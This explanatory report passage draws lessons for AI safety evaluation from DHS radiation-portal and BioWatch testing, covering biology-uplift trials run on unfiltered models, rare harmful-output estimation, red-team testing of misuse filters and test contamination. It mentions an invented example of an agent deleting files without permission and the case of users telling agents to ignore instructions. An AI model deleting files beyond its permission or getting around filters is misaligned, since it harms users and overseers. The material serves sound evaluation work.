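Trials that measure how much AI helps people are as expensive as Nevada's. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working without a teacher on laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic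 sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial measured how much help the filters would have to block and did not test the filters themselves.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been 9.1% and 6.6%, and the ratio would have been 1.38.

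The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were harder than they or their advisers had thought. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The usual sample-size formula suggests they would have needed about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

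Hong and colleagues also looked at the tasks that more people completed. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and AI users were more likely to reach all but one of them. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this model after the trial had produced few completions, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. But it uses much more of the data, and it suggests a modest benefit that the main outcome was too rare to show.

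The trial leaves open whether AI helps novices, because "no significant difference" has the same weakness here as "statistically indistinguishable" in Nevada. Someone deciding how strong a filter to build should pay more attention to the upper limit of 2.62, since a safeguard has to cope with the worst plausible case. The trial does make very large benefits from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners working alone. Newer models or more skilled users could produce a different result.

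### Nine thousand answers from ninety prompts

AI evaluators can easily run many tests, but the results can mislead them if the prompts (the requests they give the model) are too few or too alike. The formulas above assume that each run is an independent sample of the situations the evaluators care about. A hundred answers to one prompt mostly show how the model handles that prompt.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test with 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If none of the answers had been harmful, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 0.03% on the rate of harmful answers to those prompts. But the test has only 90 samples for estimating what share of all possible prompts defeats the model, so the limit on that share would be about 3%.

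The usual correction depends on how similar answers to the same prompt are:

*effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, the 9,000 answers give as much information as 9,000 independent runs. If ρ is 0.1, they give as much as about 830, and if it is 0.5, about 180. If ρ is 1, the prompt determines the outcome, and the 9,000 answers give as much information as 90 independent runs.

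The researchers allowed for this by calculating their intervals with a bootstrap over prompts. In a bootstrap, a computer draws 90 prompts at random from the original 90, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate. It does this many times, and the spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on which prompts were in the test. The method does not work when no prompt produced a failure, because every draw then gives a rate of zero. In that case evaluators should apply the rule of three to the number of prompts.

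The opposite mistake is to use many prompts but ask each only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer per request, with the model choosing its most likely next word at each step. They then took 10,000 answers per request, this time with some randomness in the choice of words, and an automatic judge marked the harmful ones.

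| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful will flag 63% of requests even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that. If every harmful answer it found from Olmo had been a mistake, its error rate would have been about two in 100,000, which would explain only 18 percentage points of the other models' figures (assuming it is equally accurate on all of them). Still, an evaluator looking for very rare failures needs a judge whose false alarms are even rarer, and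 showing that a judge meets this standard is as hard as it was for Gen-3.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

A model that gives a harmful answer to one in a million requests will give about one a day if it handles a million requests a day. Plain testing would need three million clean runs to show that the rate was below one in a million, and testers would have to repeat those runs for each kind of request. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need fewer runs, but each method relies on its own assumptions.

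In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the worst prompts in a small set to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a larger set would be. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They found that the highest probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of prompts increased.

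In an invented example, one prompt in 100 draws a harmful answer in at least 1 of every 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 does so in at least 1 of every 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent, ignoring its minus sign, falls from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling to three-quarters of its previous value with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would draw a harmful answer about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst of 1,000 prompts.

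The researchers fitted this pattern to the 10 highest probabilities in each test set, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast. In the example, if the second exponent were 3.2 instead of 3, the forecast would fall from 2% to 0.9%. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted probability was within a factor of 10 of the true one 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, as does a user who finds a prompt that works and shares it.

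Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a particular prompt produces a harmful answer. They made an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collected answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 10,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000. Evaluators would have to run the original model about 100,000 times to expect one such answer.

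The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the unsafe version must fail in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the sample will probably miss those failures and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error. Evaluators also need access to the model's internal activity and its probabilities, which an outside tester of a commercial model may not have. The estimate also applies to only one wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

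*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. The method starts many answers from the original model, pauses them at intervals, and uses signals from inside the model to choose the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. It gives those answers more computing time and weights all the answers so that this does not inflate the estimated rate of harm. If the signals do not detect how a certain harmful answer begins, the method will have little advantage over plain sampling for that answer.

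*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods for estimating them use a mathematical transformation to remove the correlations between parts of the model's internal activity, then assume that those parts vary independently. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, for instance if their extreme values tend to occur together, and the assumption mainly led the methods to overestimate the probability of rare events. Testers would make the same mistake if they multiplied the error rates of two assays that the same harmless microbe can fool, but they would underestimate how often both assays are wrong at once.

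Researchers can check all these methods only against failures common enough to count. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to measure rates far below one in 10,000. Directly checking a rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure for each request. Evaluators who report such a rate are relying on a method that has worked for more common failures, and they should give the lowest rate at which anyone has checked the method.

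## Who runs the test and what the safeguard is compared with

DHS's nuclear detection office was developing the ASP monitor and hoped to buy it. The office also ran the tests that would help decide whether it could. DHS wanted 225 ASPs in use by the end of 2008 and had scheduled the Secretary's certification for June 26, 2007. In November 2006, officials from the Department of Energy and its laboratories asked the office to test the monitors against harder masking materials. The office refused because it could not obtain the materials in time.

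In September 2007 GAO told a House subcommittee that the office's tests in Nevada were biased in the ASP's favour. Two other groups of experts reviewed the same tests and reported no bias. They had looked at different things from GAO, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

### Rehearsing with the test materials

Before the formal runs of Phase 1, the office held what it called dry runs and dress rehearsals. These were legitimate, since staff need to learn which equipment fails and which data to collect before the results count. But the suppliers also recorded the radiation from the test materials and adjusted their software to identify those materials. The suppliers had already seen almost all the materials used in the formal tests, and most of the combinations.

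Letting suppliers rehearse with the test materials is a particular problem for an advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP), because it relies on a library of known radiation signatures. Shielding alters the signature, so a supplier that has recorded one piece of uranium behind one sheet of steel can prepare its software for that arrangement. In a hypothetical example, a monitor identifies 95% of the arrangements its supplier has rehearsed and 70% of the others. If nine-tenths of the test consists of rehearsed arrangements, the monitor will score 92.5%. The relevant figure is 70%, because a smuggler will use an arrangement that nobody has rehearsed.

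The office also tested the handheld device, the ASP's rival in secondary inspection, without the step in CBP's procedure that sends inconclusive readings to the agency's laboratory service. It was therefore comparing the ASP with only part of the system that the ASP was meant to replace. The missing step lowered the handheld device's score and rehearsal raised the ASP's, so the gap between them looked wider.

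In *The Science of Security*, Lowenthal (2009), who directed the National Research Council's study of the ASP, called it a serious flaw to use the same radiation sources for calibration and testing. He also told Congress that the testers had put the handheld devices at a disadvantage by departing from procedure.

### Honest data from a flawed test

Sandia's experts compared the office's reported results with the underlying records, found that they matched, and concluded that the office's assessment "was not biased". They also saw no sign that the suppliers or the test team had manipulated the monitors' performance. GAO replied in 2008 that its criticism concerned the methods, not the data Sandia had examined.

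If a monitor identifies the material in 46 of 50 runs and the testers report 92%, the report is accurate. It is still accurate if the supplier practised on the same material the week before, but the 92% no longer predicts how well the monitor will perform at a port. Checking the test records cannot reveal this problem, because the supplier practised before anyone wrote them.

The second group was a review team that the Secretary of Homeland Security had commissioned in the summer of 2007. Its chair, George Thompson, testified in March 2008 that the procedures were not ideal but that his reviewers had seen no evidence of results "thereby biased or manipulated" (Thompson 2008, *Nuclear Smuggling Detection*). This is a stronger claim than Sandia's, because "thereby" implies that the team knew about the procedures and still found no sign that they had distorted the scores.

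To tell whether the rehearsals had helped, the review team would have needed to compare the monitors' scores on rehearsed and unrehearsed materials. The closest available data came from "special tests" that Sandia ran during Phase 1, using 12 combinations of threat, masking and shielding that differed from those in the rehearsals and formal tests. These tests were supposed to be blind, meaning that neither the suppliers nor the operators knew what each container held. However, the operators also used some of the nuclear materials to calibrate the ASPs every day, and Sandia ran each combination too few times to estimate rates of success. With more runs and entirely unfamiliar materials, the same design could have measured how much the rehearsals had helped. Nobody did this, so GAO showed that the method favoured the ASP but not by how much, and the review team's failure to find an effect is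 weak evidence that there was none.

### How independent the reviewers were

The review team was well qualified, with five specialists in radiation detection and related fields. Three veterans of military testing and procurement reviewed its draft. Everyone with access to the work signed a conflict-of-interest agreement. The team read more than 120 documents and visited four ports of entry. According to Thompson, it was free to comment on anything.

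The review team still belonged to DHS, whose under secretary for management appointed the chair, set the questions and, at first, the timetable. Schneider (2007), who held that post, told Congress he had needed the review by September 17, only weeks after it began. Thompson, the chair, worked for the Homeland Security Institute, a research body that DHS's science directorate administers. The nuclear detection office and CBP spent about three months examining the team's interim report before the team issued the final one in February 2008. The team handled this rather well by printing the two offices' response as an appendix and explaining where it agreed and disagreed. Congress received the full report, but it was for official use only, so Thompson described it only in general terms at the public hearing.

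The team was less favourable to DHS on other matters. *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* (Shea, Moteff and Morgan, 2010) reports the team's conclusion that all the testing so far had been developmental and that nobody had yet run an independent test in real conditions. The team also found too little data to assess the ASP as the first monitor that every truck drives through. GAO had already recommended that if more tests were needed, a group within DHS with no stake in the purchase should run them. James Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Thompson, drew the same conclusion from both reviews. Physics Today's *New radiation detectors for US ports leave lawmakers skeptical* (2008) quotes his warning that the lack of independent testing "can easily lead to the development and even the deployment of ineffective equipment".

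### A search for faults becomes evidence of success

Another advantage a developer has in running its own tests is that it can decide afterwards what a test was for, as the office did with Phase 3. Under the original plan, Phase 3 would look for weaknesses in the software, and its results would not support a decision on full-scale production. The office told GAO several times that only Phase 1 data would go into the report supporting certification. But at the hearing in September 2007, six months after the Phase 3 runs, the office's director announced that the Secretary could use the Phase 3 results too, although the office had not yet written the Phase 3 report.

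DHS defended the change by arguing that critics would have accused it of "cherry-picking" if it had left out any results. This is a fair point, and a Secretary should hear about a serious fault whichever test found it. GAO replied that results do not all deserve the same weight. With so few runs per test, a failure in Phase 3 was more informative than a success.

In *Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, the office's director, Oxford (2008), told Congress that failures in Phase 3 could occur even if the ASPs worked as designed, because some of the tests deliberately went beyond what the monitors had to do. He added that successes beyond those requirements were "a positive sign, rather than a sign of inherent flaws". Each claim is reasonable, but together they mean that successes on the harder tests counted for the ASPs and failures did not count against them.

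Oxford also told the subcommittee that the ASPs identified sources inside "almost all but the thickest shielding configuration tested". GAO later pointed out that, according to the office's own plan, all the shielding in Phase 3 was light. The office gave the results to the suppliers, who used them to improve their software. By the time the Secretary considered the evidence, it would have described an older version of the monitor, and the newer version would have been adjusted using results from the Phase 3 materials.

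The office could have avoided these problems by stating, before the first run, which results would count for or against certification.

### The repairs of 2008

The office corrected much of this in its next round of tests. The 2008 plan gave suppliers no part in running the Nevada tests, and GAO staff saw no suppliers there on the day they visited. The office no longer rehearsed with the threat objects from the formal runs. CBP officers operated the handheld devices and followed the agency's procedure as closely as they could. They could not consult the laboratory during the tests, so if the test object was a real threat and an officer asked for the laboratory's help, the office scored the result as correct.

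CBP also gained some power over the result. Under the test plan, a monitor could not start or finish a stage with any fault that seriously impaired it, and could have at most 10 faults that needed a workaround and 15 cosmetic ones in total. The office proposed how serious each fault was, but CBP, whose officers would use the monitors, made the final decision. One supplier's monitor took about four months longer than planned to get through the stage that checked whether it would fit into port routines, and the other supplier fell even further behind. GAO and the National Research Council committee both thought the 2008 tests were much better than the earlier ones.

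DHS's science directorate was to run the final stage, 21 days of continuous operation at a seaport, as an independent check. But testers could not hide uranium in commercial cargo there, so the directorate planned to rely on the Nevada results to judge whether the ASP detected threats. Any faults in those results would therefore carry over into its independent assessment.

The other weakness was that the monitor kept changing. After the failed trial at working crossings in early 2009, GAO warned that fixing the ASP might alter its ability to detect threats, which the office had measured the previous summer. DHS replied that adjusting the alarm settings was part of any installation, but a new setting can change the detection rate as much as new software can. DHS did plan to run selected recordings from earlier tests through a replay tool, which is an easy way to check a changed monitor, but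 the check would be weak if the supplier had used the same recordings to make the change.

### The handheld device on paper and in the field

The argument about the laboratory step mattered more than the argument about rehearsals. The review team used the 13 objects from Phase 1 to estimate what would happen if ASPs replaced handheld devices in secondary inspection. If officers sent every "unknown" reading to the laboratory, as the procedure required, the ASP made no difference to the chance of missing a threat. If officers settled many of those readings themselves, the ASP appeared to reduce that chance for nine of the 13 objects, and for most of those nine by at least 20 to 30 percent.

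Oxford argued that the second assumption was closer to the truth. The handheld devices gave an "unknown" reading in up to 60% of cases. The team estimated that officers should have been sending the laboratory at least 40,000 readings a year, but they were sending about 3,000.

Suppose, for example, that a handheld device identifies a certain threat correctly 35% of the time, gets it wrong 5% of the time, and gives an unknown reading the other 60%. If officers send every unknown reading to a laboratory that is always right, they miss 5% of the threats. If they send only 7.5% of the unknown readings and release the other trucks with unknown readings, they miss about 60%. Real officers would search some of those trucks, so the true figure lies between the two.

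The office's formal tests in 2007 used neither version of the baseline, because they left out the laboratory. The 2008 tests used the most generous version, in which officers who asked for help always received the right answer. If a port will change nothing else, the ASP should be compared with what officers actually do, as Lowenthal told Congress. But DHS also needed to know how well the handheld devices would work if officers followed the procedure, because hiring more laboratory staff might have been a better use of money than buying the ASP.

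The review team's theoretical comparison had a similar weakness, this time favoring the handheld device. It found that a well-placed handheld device could perform about as well as an advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP), but initially assumed that an officer would find the right spot and hold the device a foot from the source. Oxford replied that one reading covers about 2% of a container's surface and that covering all of it would take an hour, while the ASP needed 15 seconds.

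### The PVT monitor's unfinished software

In primary inspection, the baseline was the PVT monitor as it then worked. Software can sort the plastic's flashes of light into broad energy ranges and compare the ranges, which helps separate some nuclear materials from ordinary cargo. This technique, energy windowing, was already in use, and the researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory who had developed it thought small improvements were still possible. CBP had repeatedly urged the nuclear detection office to look into them. The office collected the necessary data in Nevada in 2008 but had not paid the laboratory to analyse them when GAO reported in May 2009.

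GAO recommended comparing the ASP with the best that the PVT monitor could do. DHS refused because experts judged that energy windowing had already delivered most of its benefit. The experts may well have been right. *The Science of Security* (2009), a briefing paper from the House Committee on Science & Technology, described the likely gain as modest. But for highly enriched uranium, DHS required the ASP to show only some improvement on the PVT monitor, so even a small improvement in the PVT monitor could have turned a pass into a failure.

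Suppose, using invented figures, that the PVT monitor detects a certain uranium object 40% of the time and the ASP detects it 46% of the time, so the ASP passes. If better software raised the PVT monitor's detection rate to 44%, the ASP's lead would shrink from six percentage points to two, and at 47% the ASP would fail. DHS was considering spending about $2 billion on its plan for the monitors, and analysing data it already had would have cost far less.

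Some of the ASP's advantage came from its software, and the National Research Council committee recommended putting similar software into the handheld devices. In its paper, the House committee complained that the office had made no effort to do so. If a new product has better software as well as better hardware, a fair test compares it with the old hardware running the better software. Otherwise the buyer cannot tell which improvement is worth paying for.

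### Developers, guests and outsiders

AI developers that test their own misuse filters and training methods are in the same position as the nuclear detection office. They know the most about the safeguard, have the most to gain from a good result, and often have a release date to meet. An outside evaluator can correct for this only if it has enough access to see what the developer did, can keep its tests secret until it runs them, and can publish what it finds.

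Companies and governments moved towards outside evaluation in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits by law.

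| Who tests | Access | Blinding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Everything | Weak, unless separate teams write the tests and adjust the safeguard | The company decides |
| Invited evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to | Good until the company reads their requests in its logs | Depends on the agreement |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Potentially everything, including tests in progress | Weak, because staff know who they are | Depends on the agreement |
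| Auditors acting under a law | Whatever the law requires | Depends on whether they run tests or inspect records | Depends on the law |
| Outsiders with no agreement | The public product only | Good, if the company does not recognise their accounts | Not subject to the company's approval |

GAO could criticise the ASP rehearsals because its staff had read the test plans, watched some of the tests and interviewed the people involved. An outsider who saw only the final score would not have known about the rehearsals. This is the best argument for embedded evaluators, who could see whether a developer had adjusted a filter on the same requests it later used as a test. But evaluators who work with the developer's staff every day would struggle to surprise them. A company could let embedded evaluators watch how it develops and tests its safeguards, and have a separate group write the blind test.

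Auditors with legal powers could reach a finding as limited as Sandia's if their job is only to confirm that published scores match the developer's records. A filter tuned on the test would pass such an audit. To catch this, the law would have to let auditors examine how the developer prepared for the test, or run a test of their own.

Congress gave outside reviewers influence over the ASP by putting a condition on its funding. From December 2007, the Secretary had to consult the National Academy of Sciences before certifying the monitor for full-scale purchase. DHS could disagree with the reviewers but could not ignore them. AI developers spend their own money, so Congress has no appropriation to withhold. A law could instead make release depend on an audit, which would give auditors more power than Congress gave the Academy, but their mistakes would also do more harm.

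Secrecy limits all these arrangements, sometimes for good reason. The Phase 3 report was classified because it showed what the monitors could not detect, and a full account of how testers defeated a misuse filter would help the next attacker. But GAO published the most important results, with their ranges, by leaving out the names of the materials. AI evaluators could likewise publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the testers' skill level without publishing the requests that worked. The agreement should let the evaluator, not the developer, decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish.

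### Keeping the test fresh

An AI developer can rehearse for a test without meaning to. If engineers train a filter on 1,000 dangerous requests and then test it on the same 1,000, the score will show how well the filter has memorized them. Most engineers know to reserve some requests for testing, but using the reserved requests repeatedly is a subtler danger. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which really blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and tests them all on the same 200 requests. By luck alone, the best version will score about 94%. If the developer releases that version, the reported score will overstate the filter's performance even though no one cheated.

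The solution is to test the chosen version once more on requests that nobody used to choose it. This is easier for an AI evaluator than it was for the nuclear detection office, because new requests cost little. But the evaluator usually has to send them through the developer's computers, where staff can read them and train the next version on them. An evaluator should therefore use each set only once, unless the developer agrees not to keep the requests and somebody can check that it hasn't kept them.

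Phase 3 also has an equivalent in AI safety testing, where developers hire testers to attack a filter so that engineers can repair the weaknesses they find. A developer should not later present the results as a measurement of safety. If the testers find 12 ways through and the engineers block all 12, repeating those attacks will produce a perfect score, but that score will show only that the repairs worked. The developer needs different testers, or at least new attacks, to estimate how many other ways through remain.

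### What an AI remedy should have to beat

A new safety measure nearly always looks good compared with no measure. The following invented results are from a test of a new training method meant to stop an AI agent from deleting files without permission.

| Version of the agent | Runs in which it deletes files without permission |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 10% |
| One added line of instructions | 5% |
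| New training method | 4% |
| New training method and the added line | 3.8% |

The researchers could truthfully report that their training method cut the misbehaviour by 60%. But the added line of instructions, which takes almost no effort, cuts it by half, and the training lowers the remaining rate by only about a quarter. The line is this agent's equivalent of energy windowing, and a test that omitted it would exaggerate the benefit of the training. The training may still be useful if it holds up better when a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions, but the researchers would have to test that separately.

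The effort spent on each method also has to be comparable. If researchers try 200 versions of their own method but run the standard method with its original settings, some of the difference in results will come from the tuning. AI agents could widen this imbalance because they can try hundreds of variations of a favoured method overnight. They can also tune the standard method, so there is little reason not to use them for both.

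Filters should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. If a new filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, while the old one blocks 90% and 0.5%, the new filter may be better or may just have a lower threshold for blocking. To find out, researchers should lower the old filter's threshold until it also blocks 5% of harmless requests. If it then blocks 96% of dangerous ones, the developer can get the improvement it wanted without replacing the old filter.

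## What happens after an alarm

A detector prevents harm only if somebody believes its alarm and acts on it in time. City officials had little reason to believe BioWatch's alarms. From 2003 to 2014 the program declared 149 of them, called BioWatch Actionable Results (BARs), and nobody linked any to an attack or a danger to public health.

### What set off the 149 alarms

GAO found in 2015 that all 149 BioWatch alarms came from the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*. Most were for *F. tularensis*, which causes tularaemia. Scientists attributed those alarms to a harmless relative that lives in the environment and shares some of its DNA. Nobody had needed to know how common this relative was before BioWatch.

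Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called the BARs false positives, although in many cases the laboratory had made no mistake. The filter had caught a real microbe, but the assay's target DNA sequence occurred in more than one organism.

| Year | BARs | Year | BARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | 2009 | 20 |
| 2004 | 19 | 2010 | 23 |
| 2005 | 4 | 2011 | 14 |
| 2006 | 9 | 2012 | 5 |
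| 2007 | 31 | 2013 | 0 |
| 2008 | 16 | 2014 | 0 |

The program stopped testing for *Brucella* in March 2008, after CDC had moved the bacterium to a lower threat category. In August 2011 it set a stricter limit on the number of PCR copying cycles a sample may need before the laboratory must call it negative. It then replaced its screening assays, and in December 2012 it added verification assays to distinguish dangerous kinds of *Francisella* from harmless ones. There were no BARs in the next two years.

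The stricter limit makes the test somewhat less sensitive. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so a laboratory that stops three cycles earlier needs about eight times as much starting DNA for a positive result. The new assays may not have reduced sensitivity, if all they do is distinguish the relative from the agent. The yearly counts don't measure how much sensitivity the program lost, because a network that could no longer detect anything would also have declared no BARs. GAO did not investigate whether the changes caused the decline, and noted that the counts had varied widely in earlier years for unexplained reasons.

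DHS told the auditors that BioWatch had "achieved proven operational success in the detection of airborne biological organisms of public concern". The BioWatch Actionable Results (BARs) support the weaker claim that the collectors and laboratories can find traces of DNA from naturally occurring organisms in city air. But most of the organisms detected were probably a harmless relative of the target pathogen.

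False alarms are likely to recur in some form, because microbes evolve and new relatives of the dangerous ones keep appearing. A different technology would bring different false alarms. GAO's *Biodefense* examines BD21, a planned replacement for BioWatch that would use sensors to look for unusual biological material in the air. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals in the same range as those from a dangerous microbe.

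### How many alarms would be attacks

An official who receives a BAR needs to know how likely it is to mean an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer if the official can estimate three quantities:

*share of alarms that are attacks = (attacks per year × probability of detection) / (attacks per year × probability of detection + false alarms per year)*

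Of the three numbers, only the false alarm rate, about 12 a year, comes from the record. The other two are guesses. Suppose that terrorists attack a monitored city once in 50 years and that BioWatch detects half of such attacks. It would then detect 0.01 attacks a year, so the share of alarms that are real would be 0.01/12.01, or about one in 1,200. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

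| Assumption changed | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,200 |
| BioWatch detects every attack | 1 in 600 |
| One attack every 10 years | 1 in 240 |
| One false alarm a year | 1 in 100 |

A perfect detector would only double the share of alarms that are real, and nearly all alarms would still be false. Cutting false alarms to one a year would do far more to make a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) credible, as long as it did not also reduce the probability of detection.

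The chance that an alarm is real also varies widely between alarms. Since no BAR in those 12 years came from the anthrax tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one false anthrax alarm every four years. If half of all attacks used anthrax, at least 2% of anthrax BARs would be real under the original assumptions, which is more than 20 times the average. Positive results from several neighbouring collectors on the same day would be even stronger evidence, though a dust storm could carry a natural microbe to all of them. After 149 harmless alarms, officials who expected another might miss these differences.

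Even a one in 1,200 chance of a real attack can justify some response. If prompt treatment after a real attack would spare 3,000 people, then responding to every BAR would spare an average of 2.5 people per alarm. That benefit justifies several hours of extra laboratory work, but probably not closing a major airport. Most health officials at a 2009 workshop run by Sandia thought that if they took drastic action after a false alarm, they would lose the credibility they would need in a real emergency.

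### Fewer alarms at the ports

Customs officers have many more innocent alarms to deal with, and can reduce them by raising a portal monitor's alarm threshold. The protection they lose depends on how much the readings from harmless and dangerous trucks overlap.

In an invented example, a truck with a hidden nuclear source gives a reading of about 1,150, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 35. Trucks loaded with tiles also average 1,150, but their standard deviation is 100 because some tiles are much more radioactive than others.

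| Alarm threshold | Tile trucks that set off the alarm | Trucks with the source that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 69% | 92% |
| 1,150 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 31% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 1,100 to 1,200 removes a little over half the innocent alarms and nearly all the protection. The officers would notice the drop in alarms the same day but might never notice the loss of protection.

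Better software can reduce alarms without this loss. Marine Link's *New approach improves detection of threat materials while reducing nuisance alarms* (2016) describes energy-sensitive settings for the plastic monitors. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which developed them, reported better detection and fewer alarms from tiles and granite. But GAO found that some of the busiest ports still had too many alarms for officers to run the monitors remotely and do other work between alarms.

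DHS planned to buy 216 new monitors for high-volume ports, with fewer innocent alarms as a key goal. GAO reported that, in tests, the new monitors gave more innocent alarms than planned. CBP officials told the auditors that the rate was also higher than that of the monitors already in use, and that they considered this unacceptable. By February 2022 the program was more than three years late.

According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the officials partly blamed the specification, which required the monitors to detect threats that CBP considered improbable. They believed that this raised the alarm rate. The objection has some force under Bayes' rule, because a requirement to detect one more kind of source can add innocent alarms every day but prevents harm only if somebody smuggles that source. But a smuggler who learned which sources the monitors ignored might choose one of them.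 The requirement also may not be the main cause of the alarms, since earlier tests had found faults that needed more than 100 corrective actions.

CBP added machine-learning software to at least 60 of its existing monitors, and officials said that innocent alarms at one port had fallen tenfold. That drop alone doesn't show that the monitors improved, because raising the alarm threshold far enough would also cut alarms tenfold. CBP should also publish the detection rates from before and after the change.

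A good setting may also stop working well over time. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CBP and the department's weapons-detection office, which jointly managed the monitors, did not monitor and maintain them well enough to ensure they kept the capabilities they needed.

### From a positive filter to medicine

An officer can search the truck when a portal monitor alarms, but after a BAR, officials have to work out what may have happened hours earlier across a whole city. The laboratory's result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the microbe reaches the collector. Local officials then assess it and hold a call, and a national conference call usually follows one or two hours later. One official told a National Academies workshop that he takes an additional hour for his own assessment before any national call.

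After a BioWatch alarm, officials may compare the result with known threats, order more tests, and grow the microbe to find out whether it is alive and which antibiotics kill it. They must then decide who was exposed and whether to evacuate anyone. To treat people, they must release medicine from the stockpile, open dispensing sites and hand it out. BioWatch does not control these last steps, and there is no standard time for completing them.

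For this reason, GAO could not determine how many lives faster detection would save. DHS said that "each hour gained in detection translates into lives saved". When GAO asked for evidence that an automatic detector would deliver the benefits DHS expected, officials said this was "common sense" and pointed to Sandia's modelling.

An earlier warning should help if everything else stays the same, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the response. Suppose that nobody falls ill in the first two days after an attack, that a tenth of the infected people fall ill on each of the next ten days, and that medicine works only if people take it before they fall ill. A city that learns of the attack on day 2 and takes 10 days to hand out the medicine, at a steady pace, treats the average person on day 7, when half of the infected people have fallen ill. A city that learns of the attack on day 5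 but needs only two days to hand out the medicine treats the average person on day 6, when 40% have fallen ill.

The city with the slower detector therefore has the better outcome. A 2005 modelling study by Wein and Craft, which GAO cites, compared the same two cities in an anthrax attack and also found more deaths in the one with the faster detector. A city that paid for a faster detector by cutting its capacity to distribute medicine could end up with more deaths than before.

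The benefit also varies with the disease. Sandia found that a 4-hour detector and a 36-hour detector lead to similar outcomes if an agent takes more than seven days to cause symptoms. In many of its estimates of lives saved, Sandia also assumed that the network had detected the attack. If the network detects only half of attacks, the expected benefit is half as large.

DHS also expected faster detection to reduce clean-up costs by keeping trains out of contaminated stations. According to Sandia, between 250 and 1,750 subway cars can enter Grand Central Terminal in New York in five hours, depending on the time and date. Detecting contamination five hours sooner could therefore save the city from having to clean that many cars.

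Evaluators studied the detection equipment more closely than what happens after an alarm. At a 2016 National Academies workshop, GAO's chief scientist said the agency's audit of BioWatch had not examined how officials decide what to declare a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR), or how well the program worked with other agencies.

### Unplugged collectors and missing exercises

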